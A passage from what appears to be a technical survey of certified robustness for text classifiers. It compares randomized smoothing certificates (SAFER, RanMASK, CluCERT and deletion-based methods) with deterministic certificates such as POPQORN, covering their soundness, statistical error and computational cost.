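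The guarantee against reordering is simpler at the highest noise level, where each copy is a full shuffle of the text. Every ordering of the same words then produces the same distribution of copies, so no reordering can change the vote. The LSTM still reached 92.4% accuracy on AG News and 83.4% on IMDB. These tasks evidently need little word order, but a classifier smoothed this way cannot use it, and word order is the main thing an LSTM adds to a bag-of-words model.

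### A large language model

In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) apply smoothing to the older model ChatGPT-3.5, using only its answers. They first use a language model to pick out the most important words of the text and discard the others. They then make copies with random words replaced by synonyms, group the copies by meaning, and count only the votes from the largest group. With 1,000 copies per text, the average certified radius was 1.58 words on SST-2, 3.51 on AG News and 1.16 on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. RanMASK reached 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80 in the same tests.

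The sampling scales to a model of this size, but the proof doesn't cover the whole procedure, so the radii are better read as estimates than as guarantees. The proof assumes that a word the attacker replaces has no effect on copies that don't keep that word. This holds if the copies have a blank in its place, but not if they have a dictionary synonym, which depends on the word it stands for. If the attacker turns "thoughtful" into "polite", the copies draw synonyms of "polite". The proof also covers only the shortened text, and changing one word in the full text could affect which words remain after shortening. It has no bound for a change in which group of copies is largest. In an appendix, the 2025 version of *CluCERT* replaces a worst-case factor with the vote share, much as RanMASK does, and acknowledges that this requires an independence assumption.

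The method also requires a lot of computation, since testing 2,000 texts from a dataset means generating two million copies. Wang, Jin and colleagues report that their dictionary substitutions make the process about 6.8 times faster than an earlier method that used a language model to fill in the blanks.

### Statistical and deterministic certificates

A smoothing certificate applies to the majority vote, and the LSTM whose predictions are counted may still misclassify the altered sentence on its own. Someone choosing a model to deploy can deploy the vote, and training for interval proofs also means replacing the original network. The replacement can be well worthwhile. On IMDB, an attack cut standard BERT's accuracy from 91% to 20.1%, while SAFER certified 87.4% accuracy for the smoothed version. But smoothing proves nothing about an LSTM already in use, so an auditor could instead use POPQORN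 or Prover, which can certify that LSTM directly.

The guarantee is also statistical. At SAFER's error rate of 1% per text, a test on 1,250 reviews could wrongly certify 12 or 13 of them on average if none were robust. With 5,000 copies and two classes, SAFER subtracts 0.046 from the vote margin to allow for sampling error. Reducing the error rate to one in a million raises this allowance only to 0.076. More sampling cannot correct the error from an approximation such as RanMASK's $\beta$, which the stated confidence doesn't include.

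The certificate also describes the vote over all possible copies, but a deployed system has to estimate that vote from a new sample. In the worked example, replacing three words could reduce the right class's share of the vote to 56.4%. If the system classified 100 copies, the right class would then lose about one time in twelve. With 1,000 copies, it would almost never lose.

Random sampling requires many runs of the classifier for every prediction. An LSTM with a deterministic certificate runs once per prediction, and interval bounds add about two more runs when a certificate is needed. SAFER needs 5,000 runs for a certificate and Text-CRS needs 100,000. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer, and a graphics processor can classify many of the sampled copies at once because they are independent. Several thousand runs of a small LSTM may even take less time than POPQORN, which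 needs 12.7 minutes per sentence.

Smoothing's clearest advantage is the range of changes it can cover. RanMASK needs no synonym list and covers misspellings that no embedding table contains. Random deletion also covers edits that change a text's length. If each word is deleted from a copy with probability 0.9, an inserted word survives in only a tenth of the copies, and the rest could have been made from the original text. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced this method for sequence classifiers, and *CERT-ED* (2024) extended it to text with more than two classes. *AdaptDel* (2025) also uses only deletions as noise, and certifies against insertions, deletions and substitutions together. ARC's interval bounds cover such edits too, but only those its user has specified as programs.

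A guarantee against any word replacement also covers replacements that should change the answer, such as "hate" for "love". SAFER avoids this by allowing only replacements from a list of synonyms, so its certificates depend on the quality of that list.
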